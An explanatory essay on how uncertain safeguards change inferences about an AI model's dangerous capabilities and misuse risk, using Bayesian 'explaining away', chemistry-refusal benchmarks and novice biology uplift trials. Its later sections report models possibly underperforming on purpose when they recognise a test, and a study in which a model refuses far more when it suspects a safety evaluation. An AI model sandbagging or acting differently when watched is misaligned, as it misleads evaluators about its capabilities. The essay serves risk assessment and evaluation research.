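# How safeguards of uncertain effectiveness should change beliefs about an AI model's dangerous capabilities and misuse risk

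## How a safeguard changes what the evidence says about a model

Large AI models can answer questions that matter to people who want to do serious damage, such as how to grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's network. Developers add safeguards that keep some requests from getting a useful answer. These safeguards protect the public, but they also make it harder to judge how dangerous a model is. Suppose the public has used a model for a year with no known serious harm. The model may lack dangerous capabilities, or it may have substantial ones that the safeguards kept people from using. The absence of known harm is unsurprising in either case, but the two cases call for quite different decisions about what to do with the model next.

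Researchers in statistics, computer science and psychology have long studied how to divide belief between two explanations of one observation, and their results apply to AI models with little change. It helps to separate what the model could do from how much harm to expect from it in its present form, because new information about safeguards can raise one estimate and lower the other.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

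A model's *dangerous capability* is what it could contribute to serious harm if it answered every request as well as it can, whether or not it actually does. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers a usable test: a skill is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. In Musheno's account, each actor already has some of the necessary expertise, money, materials and access, and the model can supply more. A claim about dangerous capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a kind of user, since an explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a novice without centrifuges but may help a state that has them rather more.

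*Misuse risk* is the expected harm from people deliberately using the model to do damage: the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes. It depends on the model's capability, how many people try to misuse it, how well safeguards limit their use of it, and what other obstacles they face.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025), from the British government body that tests advanced models, has a slightly narrower definition, which covers technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a system. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the full set that a hypothetical developer might use:

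- Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It usually leaves in place the knowledge that the model would need to answer them.
- Classifiers are separate models that read requests or answers. They block what they judge dangerous and log the incident.
- Monitoring and bans act on users over time. Someone who keeps making suspicious requests first loses access temporarily, then gets a warning, then a permanent ban, and in bad enough cases a human reviewer reports the person to the authorities.
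- Access limits, such as identity checks, make it hard for a banned user to return under another name. A developer can also reserve some functions for vetted customers.

The developer in this example also pays people who report jailbreaks (techniques for getting past the safeguards) and updates its models every 24 hours to block those techniques. The AI Security Institute classes such upkeep separately, as "maintenance safeguards", because a defence that works at launch can stop working later.

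Developers can also try to remove harmful material from a model's training data, so that the capability never develops. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second key update (November 2025), calls these techniques promising. They may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text, and training datasets are so large that it is hard to be sure all the harmful material is gone. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also mentions suppressing a capability after training, alongside teaching the model to refuse. Where filtering or suppression succeeds, the model is safe because it lacks the capability, so there are no longer two explanations to choose between. The reasoning below concerns safeguards that leave the capability in place.

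The *effectiveness* of a safeguard is the share of misuse that it prevents against a stated kind of attacker. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. A safeguard that prevents most misuse by such a novice may prevent much less by a trained team. The AI Security Institute, in its summary *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, therefore advises developers to name the threat actors and the assumptions behind any claim about their safeguards. *Residual risk* is the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place, allowing for the chance that they fail. To estimate it, Clymer and colleagues compare the model before and after mitigation. The version before mitigation is "helpful-only", meaning that its developer trained it to answer all requests.

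If everybody knew how effective the safeguards were, an observer could simply correct for them. Often nobody knows, including the developer.

### Explaining away

Harry, who is allergic to cats, starts to sneeze while visiting a new acquaintance. He may be getting a cold, or there may be a cat in the house. He then notices small paw-prints on the furniture. Most people would conclude that a cold is now less likely. The paw-prints have no direct bearing on colds, but they make a cat more likely, and a cat would explain the sneezing. If Harry then hears a small dog barking next door, the dog would explain the paw-prints, so a cat becomes less likely and a cold becomes more likely again.

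The example comes from *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013), which dates from about 1990 but appeared online later. In the paper, Harry's probability of having a cold before he sneezes is 0.08, and the probability that a cat is nearby is 0.10. The sneeze raises the probability of a cold to 0.52. On the same numbers, if a cat then walked in, the probability of a cold would fall back to about 0.1, so the sneeze would no longer be much evidence for a cold.

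This pattern is called *explaining away*. When two causes could each account for an observation, learning that one is present makes the other less probable. The psychologist Harold Kelley called this inference "discounting" in 1972, and Max Henrion discussed the same kind of inference in 1986. The current name comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes his 1988 book for the general principle and its best-known example, in which a burglar alarm goes off and the owner fears a burglary. The owner then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so a burglary becomes less likely.

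Explaining away does not always occur when two causes share an effect. Henrion and Druzdzel give a condition that determines when it does, provided the causes are independent beforehand. They compare two products. The first is the probability of the effect when both causes are present times its probability when neither is. The second is its probability with only one cause present times its probability with only the other. Each cause explains the other away if the first product is smaller than the second, but if it is larger, learning of one cause makes the other *more* likely. In their example of the latter, fire needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, so someone who sees smoke and then finds the flammable material has more reason to suspect a spark. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, gave a general analysis of the property that separates the two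 patterns, which they called product synergy. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, make the same point in words, saying that explaining away occurs when one cause matters less for producing the effect once the other is present.

Now suppose a model has caused no known harm. This could be because the model lacks dangerous capability or because its safeguards work, and either is enough by itself. If neither is true, there may still be no known harm, perhaps because nobody capable of using the model for harm tried to, but this is less than certain. The probability of no known harm given both causes, multiplied by its probability given neither, is therefore less than one. The product of its probabilities given each cause alone is one, so explaining away applies. Someone who sees a clean record should become less confident that the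 model lacks dangerous capability if they learn that the safeguards were excellent, and more confident if they learn that the safeguards were useless.

A related effect appears across many models. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a university that admits students either for ability or for their parents' donations. Among the admitted students, wealth and ability are negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the population, because students who lacked one needed the other to get in. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Models with clean records are selected in the same way, so the poorly guarded ones will tend to be less capable, even if capability and safeguard quality are unrelated among models in general. Their clean records therefore don't show that weak safeguards are harmless.

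The same applies when a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, since a low score can come from inability or refusal.

### How well people discount

Most people reason about Harry's sneeze without difficulty, and even young children can do something similar. In a classic experiment reviewed by Ambuehl and colleagues, children see several objects together set off a machine. When they learn that one of the objects can set it off alone, they become less inclined to think that a second object is also a cause. In an experiment by Morris and Larrick (1995), adults read an essay supporting Fidel Castro. They knew there was a 50% chance that the author had chosen a side freely. Otherwise, the author had been assigned a side, with for and against equally likely. When they learned that the author had been assigned a side, they became significantly less confident that the author favoured Castro.

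It is more doubtful that people discount *enough*. *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013) lists several researchers in the older psychological literature who concluded that people discount too little and others, back to 1972, who concluded that they discount too much. The later evidence heavily favours the view that they discount too little. Ambuehl and colleagues summarise it as showing that judgments usually move in the right direction, but by less than the calculation requires.

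Rottman and Hastie (2015) found a worse result in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* They suspected that participants in earlier studies had failed because they had only heard the causes described and could not know how strong they were. So they showed 51 students 32 cases, one at a time, in which two bodily variables each influenced a third. Each cause was present half of the time and, alone, produced the effect half of the time. The effect never occurred without at least one cause. The students earned money for correct answers. Given only that the effect had occurred, the right probability for one of the causes was 0.71, and it should have dropped to 0.60 when they learned that the other cause was also present. The students' average answer instead rose from 0.59 to 0.70. When they learned that the other cause was absent, they should have been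 certain that the remaining one was present, because nothing else could have produced the effect, but their average answer was 0.69.

In *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017), Rehder and Waldmann trace such errors to an associative habit they call the rich-get-richer principle. People treat the items in a causal story as going together, so the presence of one makes them expect the rest.

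Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, found another reason, which is that people miss small shifts. They told 37 participants about a fictional disease carried by three kinds of mosquito, and asked only whether a new fact made a particular bite more likely, less likely or neither. Learning that another mosquito had *not* bitten the patient should have raised the probability by about 16 percentage points, and about two-thirds of the answers were correctly "more likely". Learning that another mosquito *had* bitten the patient should have lowered it by only about 4 points, and participants answered "less likely" no more often than they would have by guessing.

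This may not all be error. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on problems that deliberately left the probabilities open. They measured how much lower belief in one cause was when the other cause was present than when it was absent. The difference was about 0.1 for the students and much larger for most of the language models. The researchers think the students were allowing for influences that the problem did not mention, while the language models stuck closely to the stated rule. Allowing for such influences is often sensible, and a model's clean record may well have some, such as a shortage of serious attackers or harm that nobody traced to its source.

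None of these experiments involved an AI model's safeguards. If the habits carry over, people are likely to treat "the safeguards work" and "the model is not dangerous" as the same good news, so that proof of the first makes them more confident of the second. If the model has a clean record, that proof should make them less confident of the second. The risk of this mistake is a good reason to do the calculation explicitly.

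### The formula

Three quantities are enough for a simple version:

- *c* is the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that the model has the dangerous capability in question.
- *s* is the probability that the safeguards work, which here means that they stop all the relevant misuse.
- *q* is the chance of harm during the period if the model is capable and unprotected.

Harm requires a capable model *and* failed safeguards, and even then it happens only with probability *q*. So if the model is capable, the chance of harm in the period is (1 − *s*)*q*, and the chance of a quiet period is 1 − (1 − *s*)*q*. If the model is not capable, a quiet period is certain. Weighting the two cases by their prior probabilities gives the overall chance of a quiet period:

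P(no harm) = *c*(1 − (1 − *s*)*q*) + (1 − *c*) = 1 − *c*(1 − *s*)*q*

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model is capable, given that nothing happened. It is the share of the quiet outcomes that comes from capable models:

**P(capable | no harm) = *c*(1 − (1 − *s*)*q*) / (1 − *c*(1 − *s*)*q*)**

Suppose an observer starts with no idea about either the model or its safeguards, so that *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, and thinks that a capable, unprotected model would lead to harm within the period with probability *q* = 0.6. These numbers are purely illustrative. There are four possible situations, each with a prior probability of a quarter:

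| Model | Safeguards | Prior | Chance of no harm | Probability after a quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Work | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Capable | Fail | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Not capable | Work | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Not capable | Fail | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

The quiet period is evidence against only one row, the capable model with failed safeguards. The two rows for a capable model now add up to 0.35/0.85, or 0.41, so the probability that the model is capable has fallen only a little from 0.50.

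Next, suppose testers establish that the safeguards work and did so throughout the period. The two remaining rows are equally likely, so belief in capability returns to 0.50. Working safeguards would have kept the period quiet whether or not the model was capable, so the quiet is not evidence about capability. If the testers instead establish that the safeguards fail and failed throughout, the remaining rows have probabilities of 0.12 (capable) and 0.29 (not capable), and belief in capability drops to 0.29. Nothing happened even though the model was unprotected for the whole period, which is evidence that it lacks the capability.

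These movements of 9 and 12 percentage points are close to the size at which participants in Cruz and colleagues' study began to notice a change.

The result depends heavily on *s*. An observer who begins with 90% confidence in the safeguards would move only from 0.50 to 0.48 after the same quiet period. So the stronger a developer's case that its safeguards work, the less its clean record can support a claim that the model was harmless to begin with.

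### Why risk moves the other way

The chance of harm in the *next* period depends on a single row of the table, the capable model with failed safeguards. After one quiet period that row has probability 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12, and multiplying by *q* gives a chance of harm of 0.07. In symbols:

P(harm next | no harm so far) = *c*(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)*q* / (1 − *c*(1 − *s*)*q*)

It is tempting to take a short cut and multiply the new belief in capability by the old doubt about the safeguards and by *q*, which would be 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. That figure is too high, because the quiet period was also evidence about the safeguards. Belief that they work rose from 0.50 to 0.59, and among the capable models it rose to 0.71. (The short cut would be right if the safeguards were *known* to stop half of all attempts, as opposed to having an even chance of stopping everything. Uncertainty about effectiveness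 and middling effectiveness are different things, and they leave different risks after the same clean record.)

Now the testers report that the safeguards fail. The probability that the model has the dangerous capability drops to 0.29, but no working safeguard prevents harm, so the chance of harm in the next period is 0.29 × 0.6, or 0.17.

| What the observer knows | Belief that the model is capable | Chance of harm in the next period |
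|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| One quiet period, effectiveness unknown | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| One quiet period, safeguards work | 0.50 | 0 |
| One quiet period, safeguards fail | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Bad news about the safeguards thus lowers belief in capability and more than doubles the expected harm. In the simple version, proof that the safeguards fail always lowers belief in capability and raises expected harm, whatever the particular numbers, as long as the observer had some uncertainty on each point. The risk increases more when the observer had been relying more on the safeguards. For the observer who began with 90% confidence, the chance of harm in the next period rises from about 0.01 to the same 0.17, an increase of about fourteen times.

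The chance of harm in the next period is relevant to deciding whether to keep the model in service as it is. Belief in capability is relevant to judging what would happen if the safeguards disappeared, for instance because thieves copied the model or the developer published it for anyone to alter. The model whose safeguards had worked throughout is the safest in the table for current use, but without safeguards it would have the highest chance of harm, 0.30 per period, assuming the same *q*. The model whose safeguards had failed all along would stay at 0.17.

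### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that capability and safeguards are independent before we see the evidence, that observers detect all harm, and that *q* stays constant. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

The weakest assumption is probably that whether the safeguards work is independent of whether the model is capable. Developers often add strong safeguards because they suspect that a model is dangerous, in which case good safeguards are a sign of capability. Suppose the safeguards work for 70% of capable models and 30% of the others, with everything else as before. After a quiet period, the probability that the model is capable is 0.45. Proof that the safeguards work raises it to 0.70, and proof that they fail lowers it to 0.15. Both changes are in the same direction as under independence, but much larger.

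The dependence could also run the other way. More capable models might be harder to protect, perhaps because there are more ways to extract something useful from them. If the safeguards work for only 30% of capable models and 70% of the others, belief in capability after a quiet period is 0.37, and proof that the safeguards fail raises it to 0.48. This is the reverse of explaining away, and Cruz and colleagues describe the same reversal with their mosquitoes. If two kinds rarely bite but nearly always bite together, evidence of one bite is evidence of the other, even though either alone would explain the disease. So an observer needs a view on why this model has these safeguards before asking how much to discount. The conclusion about risk changes less between the two variants. In both, proof that the safeguards fail more than doubles the chance of harm in the next period, from 0.04 to 0.09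 in the first and from 0.11 to 0.29 in the second.

Detection matters because a quiet period means only that no harm is known. If somebody notices harm and connects it with the model only half of the time, *q* in the formula for belief must fall from 0.6 to 0.3, while the true chance of harm stays at 0.6. Belief in capability then falls only to 0.46 after a quiet period. The chance of harm in the next period is 0.11, compared with 0.07 under perfect detection, and rises to 0.25 if the safeguards turn out to fail. With no detection at all, a clean record would not change any of the beliefs. Cruz and colleagues make the general point that uncertain evidence about an effect makes explaining away weaker but does not change its direction.

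Observers can also blame a model for harm it had no part in. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period of an incident that looks like misuse of the model but has another origin. If such an incident occurs, belief in capability rises to 0.79. If testers then show that the safeguards fail, it rises further, to 0.86, and if they show that the safeguards work, it returns to 0.50. The model can cause harm only if it is capable and its safeguards fail, so after a suspicious incident, evidence for either condition makes the other more credible. A test showing that safeguards fail should therefore lower belief in capability for a model with a clean record and raise it for a model under suspicion.

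The assumption of a constant *q* matters most for long records. If *q* and the state of the safeguards stay the same, each further quiet period lowers belief in capability, but by less than the one before. Three quiet periods bring that belief down to 0.35, and no number of them can bring it below one-third, because they cannot rule out a capable model behind working safeguards. If testers then show that the safeguards had failed during all three periods, belief falls to 0.06. A long quiet history therefore becomes strong evidence against capability only once it is clear that nothing was protecting the model.

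In practice *q* will probably change, because it depends on who is trying to misuse the model. For example, few people with bad intentions could have used the model in its first period, making *q* 0.1, and many could use it in the next, making *q* 0.6. The absence of harm in the first period would then be weak evidence. The chance of harm in the next period would be 0.14 if the safeguards' effectiveness is unknown and 0.28 if the safeguards fail, compared with 0.07 and 0.17 in the original example.

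The AI Security Institute recommends reassessing safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks can undo a defence that was adequate at launch. When testers defeat a safeguard, the hole they found may have been open the whole time, or a new technique may have opened it recently. If the hole is old, the model was unprotected during the quiet period, so belief in capability is 0.29 and the chance of harm in the next period is 0.17, as above. If the hole is new, the safeguards had been working until it opened, so the quiet period is not evidence about the model. Belief in capability then returns to 0.50, and the chance of harm in the next period is 0.30. If the testers cannot tell how old the hole is, belief in capability stays at 0.41 and the chance of harm is 0.25.

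## Tests in which failure may be refusal: four chatbots and two biology trials

To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester can ask it questions and grade the answers. A low score, like a clean record of public use, may be due to either the model's inability or its safeguards. The tester can more easily tell which than someone who only sees the record, because the tester can read each answer and sometimes repeat the test on a version of the model that does not refuse.

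### What one failed test is worth

Suppose a tester gives even odds on whether a model has some dangerous skill. A model with the skill passes the test 90% of the time when it tries to answer, and a model without it never passes. Because of its safeguards, the model refuses, or quietly gives a worse answer than it could, 80% of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

A capable model passes only if it tries and then succeeds, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. It therefore fails with a probability of 0.82, while a model without the skill fails every time. Bayes' rule gives:

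P(capable | failed) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45

The failure lowers belief in capability by only five percentage points, because failure was likely whether or not the model had the skill. A helpful-only version always tries, so if it had the skill, it would fail the same test only 10% of the time. If it fails, replacing 0.82 with 0.10 in the calculation lowers belief in capability to 0.09.

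| What the tester learns | Belief that the model is capable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| The deployed model failed, and nobody knows whether it tried | 0.45 |
| The deployed model openly refused | 0.50 |
| The deployed model tried and failed | 0.09 |
| A helpful-only version failed | 0.09 |
| Either version passed | 1.00 |

An open refusal does not change the estimated probability that a model is capable, because the example assumes that capable and incapable models refuse equally often. If developers put stricter safeguards on models they suspect are capable, a refusal is weak evidence of capability.

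A pass means the same thing whether or not the model has safeguards, because safeguards can only make a model look less capable than it is. A safeguarded model's score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do, apart from the occasional lucky guess on a multiple-choice test.

Asking more questions may help less than one would expect. If the model holds back at random from one question to the next, ten failures in a row lower belief in capability to 0.12, and about twelve lower it as much as a single failure by the helpful-only version. But if there is an 80% chance that the model always holds back on the whole subject and a 20% chance that it never does, belief is 0.44 after ten failures and would be the same after a thousand, because they cannot rule out a capable model that never tries. This case is probably more realistic, since developers usually train refusals by subject.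 A tester who has only the deployed model may be unable to tell refusal from inability, however long the test is.

### Open refusals and hidden ones

When a model openly refuses a question, the tester can set that answer aside and score the rest. In the example, this recovers nearly all the evidence that testing the helpful-only version would have given, since a real attempt that fails lowers belief to 0.09. But a model tends to refuse the most dangerous questions, so the remaining answers are to milder ones, and a poor score on those is weaker evidence about the skill that worried the tester.

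Even open refusals need to be sorted by their reason. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, distinguish requests that a model should not fulfil, such as instructions for a crime, from requests that it cannot fulfil because it lacks the information or the right kind of input. Only a "cannot" refusal is some evidence of inability. They divide refusals into 16 categories and trained classifiers to recognise them. Because the boundary between categories is blurry, they had four people independently label each of 500 refusals, and they allow one answer to belong to several categories. Their method relies on the text of the exchange, so if a model has the information but answers that it doesn't, the refusal will look like a "cannot".

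Hidden underperformance is harder to deal with, because the model gives a vague, incomplete or wrong answer without any sign that it could have done better. Refusal training might cause this unintentionally by making answers on sensitive subjects cautious and thin, or a developer might cause it on purpose. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter determined users better than refusals, which are easy to recognise and prompt people to look for another way in. They may be right about deterrence, but a developer who did this would make its deployed model almost impossible for outsiders to test, because any wrong answer could be the result of a safeguard.

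A model might also underperform deliberately, without being designed to, when it recognises a test and its training has given it some reason to score badly. Testing a helpful-only version does not fully solve this problem, because training a model not to refuse does not guarantee that it tries its best. The 0.09 in the example would therefore be too low for a model suspected of deliberate underperformance.

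Some evidence shows how models respond when they recognise tests, though it concerns open refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They chose 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to produce reasoning that mentioned a test, and collected 500 answers to each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it described the user as testing its safety.

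These figures show a correlation, and some requests may both look like safety tests and invite refusal for other reasons. When each request counts equally, the gap narrows to about 39% against 74%. The figures also come from a single model, and Zhuang and Aranguri could count only the awareness that it put into words. The gap is still large enough to matter. In the worked example, a tester who scored refusals as failures would end up with a belief in capability of 0.29 at the lower rate and 0.45 at the higher one. If the pattern holds more widely, a test that looks like a safety test will make the model appear less capable than it is and its safeguards appear stronger than an ordinary user would find them.

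### A version that answers everything

The most direct remedy is to test a model that does not refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, sets two requirements for a version without safeguards. It should refuse no request, and it should do at least as well as the deployed model on subjects where neither would refuse. If it does worse on ordinary chemistry, for example, its maker may have damaged it, and its failures on dangerous chemistry are weaker evidence that the underlying model lacks the ability.

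Developers do not always have a helpful-only version of a model. They may train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it for other purposes, so there may never have been a finished model that did not yet refuse. They then have to make a helpful-only version specially for the test.

A version of the model without safeguards is more dangerous to keep, because anyone who stole it could use the model's full capability. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this objection and answer that developers can restrict access to these versions and secure them well. That seems adequate for a developer that already has to protect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of its main product, though the extra version gives thieves another target.

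Another objection is that a developer needs to show only that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that the safeguards hold, not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that the results also inform later decisions. Evidence that safeguards fail on a harmless model is a warning about its more capable successors, and evidence of dangerous capability behind good safeguards shows how much effort to put into preventing theft. A simpler reply is that a developer who wants to argue that the model lacks the capability needs to test the helpful-only version anyway, because a deployed model's failure on a test is weak support for that argument, as the worked example shows.

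Even a test of a helpful-only version may understate what the model can do, because better prompts or additional tools might draw out more than the testers did. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat these scores as lower bounds, to which decision-makers should add a margin of safety.

### Four chatbots from 2024

Bowen and colleagues also tried to measure capability and refusal separately in four released models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four date from 2024, so their scores are outdated, but the comparison still shows how the two measurements can diverge.

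The researchers had no access to helpful-only versions, so they looked for questions that the deployed models would answer. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could contribute to weapons. These questions are designed to be mild enough not to set off safeguards, and the models almost never refused them. The researchers used the share of correct answers to estimate capability.

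To measure refusal, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests closer to what a person developing a chemical weapon might ask. They kept only the 39 requests that a separate safety classifier labeled unsafe. Another automated grader then assessed whether each model had complied.

| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Compliance with the dangerous requests |
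|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

For these four models, refusal was a poor guide to knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro did far worse on the chemistry than o1, but an observer who saw only the responses to the 39 requests would have put them on the same level, since both usually refused. The same observer would have thought GPT-4o much more dangerous than o1, although the two had about equal knowledge.

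Bowen and colleagues combine the two measurements in a four-way table of what a developer should do:

| | The model refuses consistently | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | The risk is probably minimal, even if the developer publishes the weights. | The model may be safe to release, but more capable successors will need better safeguards. |
| **Dangerous capability found** | The model may be safe behind a restricted interface. The developer should not publish the weights, and must protect them from theft. | The developer should not release the model in any form until the safeguards improve. |

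A model's classification depends on how much capability counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 60% correct answers, GPT-4o is capable and compliant, the worst combination, while o1 is capable but well guarded, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro fall into the safest group. If the threshold is 80%, none of the four models counts as dangerously capable, and only GPT-4o's weak refusals remain a concern. The researchers present both thresholds as illustrations, and the study doesn't show which is right. A percentage of correct answers does not translate in any obvious way into what a person could do with the model's help.

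Most of the method's other weaknesses concern the top row of the table. The multiple-choice scores came from deployed models, so they are lower bounds, which can show that a model's capability is above the danger line but not that it is below it. They therefore don't support Bowen and colleagues' suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with published weights. The scores could also overstate or understate how much practical help a model can give, because picking the right option from a list is easier in some ways than writing a working procedure and harder in others.

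The models openly refused almost none of the multiple-choice questions, but they may still have underperformed in hidden ways. Bowen and colleagues offer some reassurance from Meta's open-weight Llama-3 models, which kept their accuracy on the same chemistry questions after fine-tuning had removed most of their refusals. If safeguards had been quietly lowering the scores, we would expect the fine-tuning to raise them. This supports the method for Llama-3 and makes it more plausible for the other models, without proving it.

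The compliance figures are rough as well. With 39 requests, a measured rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 27%. The figures also come from plain requests, so they are probably lower bounds on what someone who knows how to get past safeguards could obtain. Both measurements can therefore make a model look safer than it is, and the table's combination of no dangerous capability and consistent refusal is the hardest to establish.

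### Novices at a computer

Tests like these leave out the people who would use the model. In February 2026 two groups of researchers published trials that included such people, and the results seem at first to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and alternated between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer coding task under one of these conditions. The eight sets of tasks were all done on a computer and covered subjects such as troubleshooting in virology and handling human pathogens. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

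Participants given access to models could switch freely among OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and various others. Claude Opus 4 became available about halfway through. The paper describes the models as having safeguards, so these were not helpful-only versions.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The probability of a correct answer rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. Novices with models scored higher on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the virology test they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without models and 0.222 for experts who had the internet but no models.

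The participants succeeded despite the safeguards, so refusal cannot explain the result. It is good evidence that these models could help novices with these tasks, and it gives a lower bound on how much. A helpful-only version might have helped more. The participants also failed to get everything they could from the models they had, since models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the best model alone scored 0.492 and the novices with models scored 0.253.

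The results contain one clear example of refusal counted as failure. On a long virology design task, the researchers also tested four models alone and scored each refusal as zero. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts. The novices, with or without models, beat the average of the four, but that average reflects both the models' ability and their refusals. For example, if two models refused every prompt and the other two scored 0.8, the average would be 0.4, a score that no model received. Zhang and colleagues disclose the problem and advise caution about this task. On another task, which the paper describes in little detail, neither group of novices scored anything. The models' inability, their safeguards or the difficulty of the task for novices could each explain that.

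The most quoted finding about safeguards, that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite them, is less well supported than it sounds. After each task, participants wrote free-form notes about how it had gone. A language model then checked the notes for signs of trouble with safeguards, such as repeated refusals, and found none for 89.6% of the participants. The suggested topics included times when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not safeguards, so a participant who met a refusal, rephrased the question and moved on might not have mentioned it.

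The safeguards may still be useful, for two further reasons. Some participants had experience in testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at avoiding refusals than most novices. And the tasks were mostly test questions, which a model may treat differently from a request that reveals an intention to do harm. But the trial does show that the safeguards did not prevent a large improvement on legitimate-looking biology questions. This matters for misuse because a careful attacker would also try to ask such questions.

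### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks based on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The materials were low-risk, and the virus was a harmless one common in laboratory work.

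The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The participants could use the leading models from three companies. At the start these included o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and the Gemini 2.5 models from Google. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added after their release in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, but switching off a classifier does not undo refusal training, which is part of the model itself, and Hong and colleagues do not describe the models as helpful-only. So the trial was somewhere between a test of the public product and a test with no safeguards.

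But refusal probably doesn't explain the result. The tasks used harmless materials, and participants had no reason to make requests that sounded malicious. Hong and colleagues attribute the difficulties mostly to other causes. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may have been unable to tell good advice from bad, or may not have known what to ask next. Much of the work also depends on physical skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

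In a trial with people, failure has a third possible explanation besides the model's inability or refusal. The model may give the right answer freely, but the user may be unable to turn it into a result. The two trials make this plausible. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models alone often outscored novices using models, and in the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Users' lack of skill is a real obstacle to misuse and belongs in an estimate of risk, but it could also hide capabilities that a more skilled user might reveal.

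The laboratory trial was also too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose an observer thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds of success and that they made no difference. Learning only that the result was non-significant would lower the observer's belief in the doubling from 0.50 to about 0.40. Learning the actual counts, which were slightly worse with models, would lower it to roughly 0.3, a substantial change that still leaves the doubling quite possible.

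Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Among participants with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

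The results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. A model can make novices much better at answering questions about virology but only slightly better at carrying out the work, because the hands-on part is a separate obstacle. Safeguards also cannot explain the difference between the trials. If refusals had been the main obstacle for novices, the benefit would probably have been larger in the trial without classifiers, but it was larger in the trial with ordinary safeguards.

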